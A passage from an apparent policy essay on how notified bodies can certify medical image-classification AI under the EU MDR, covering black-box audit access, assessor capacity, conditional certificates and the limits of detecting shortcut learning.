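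Trade secrets need not prevent this testing. Liu and colleagues say that companies rarely give auditors access to a model's code and parameters, but that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and receiving the outputs. That is enough for the paired test, the clean cases and the new site. The company can run searches that need the model's activations itself, because their results only suggest what to test. If the assessor submits images through a web portal, however, the company could keep them and train on them. The assessor should therefore run the test on a sealed copy of the product, or use each set of images only once.

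The hardest objection to answer is that notified bodies may lack the capacity for this work. Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues contacted 40 notified bodies for a CORE-MD study, *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025), and 13 answered. The few that explained why they declined mentioned their workload, too many other surveys or a lack of expertise in the subject. But an assessor can check the date on a test plan or recalculate a flip rate from a spreadsheet of paired outputs without being a specialist in machine learning. The manufacturer can do the rest of the work, and the notified body can repeat a sample of it. Judging whether an edited image is realistic or whether a search for shortcuts was thorough takes more expertise, which some bodies will have to hire or share.

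The same survey suggests that restricted certificates are rare. It covered implants and other high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021, under the law before the MDR. Only three of the 13 bodies had issued certificates with restrictions, and these made up about 1% of all certificates. One body described three devices it had approved on condition that the manufacturer carried out a follow-up study. It later cancelled one certificate, lifted the restrictions on another and continued the study of the third. Three cases are few, but they show that a notified body can revise its decision in response to new evidence. Dobrzynska and colleagues add that such conditions need credible sanctions, such as cancelling the certificate if the manufacturer doesn't complete the study.

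### Shortcuts nobody has named

Even a complete file of evidence can't show that no other shortcut exists. Liu and colleagues say that a nearly infinite number of factors could distort a medical model's results, so no list of tested features can cover them all.

Explanation methods may not reveal a shortcut that the assessor doesn't already suspect. To confirm a visible shortcut with a heatmap, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and explaining the class associated with it, which requires knowing what to look for. They found the same limitation in a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method at detecting shortcuts and concludes that some may detect unknown ones. Even if they can, finding some shortcuts doesn't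 prove that none are left.

Representative clinical data put an upper bound on the harm that a model's shortcuts currently cause. Suppose the model misclassifies 240 of 3,000 consecutive patients at a new clinic. All of its shortcuts together, identified or not, can have caused at most those 240 errors. But some of the 2,760 correct answers may also depend on a shortcut and could become errors when the clinic buys a new camera or changes how it takes photographs, a risk that no test on current patients can measure.

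The certificate and the instructions for use should name the features the manufacturer tested, the forms they took and the equipment involved. Neither document should describe the model as free of shortcuts or bias. Users also need a simple way to report a suspicious result, even when a doctor catches the mistake in time, because another clinic may not have the same safeguard.
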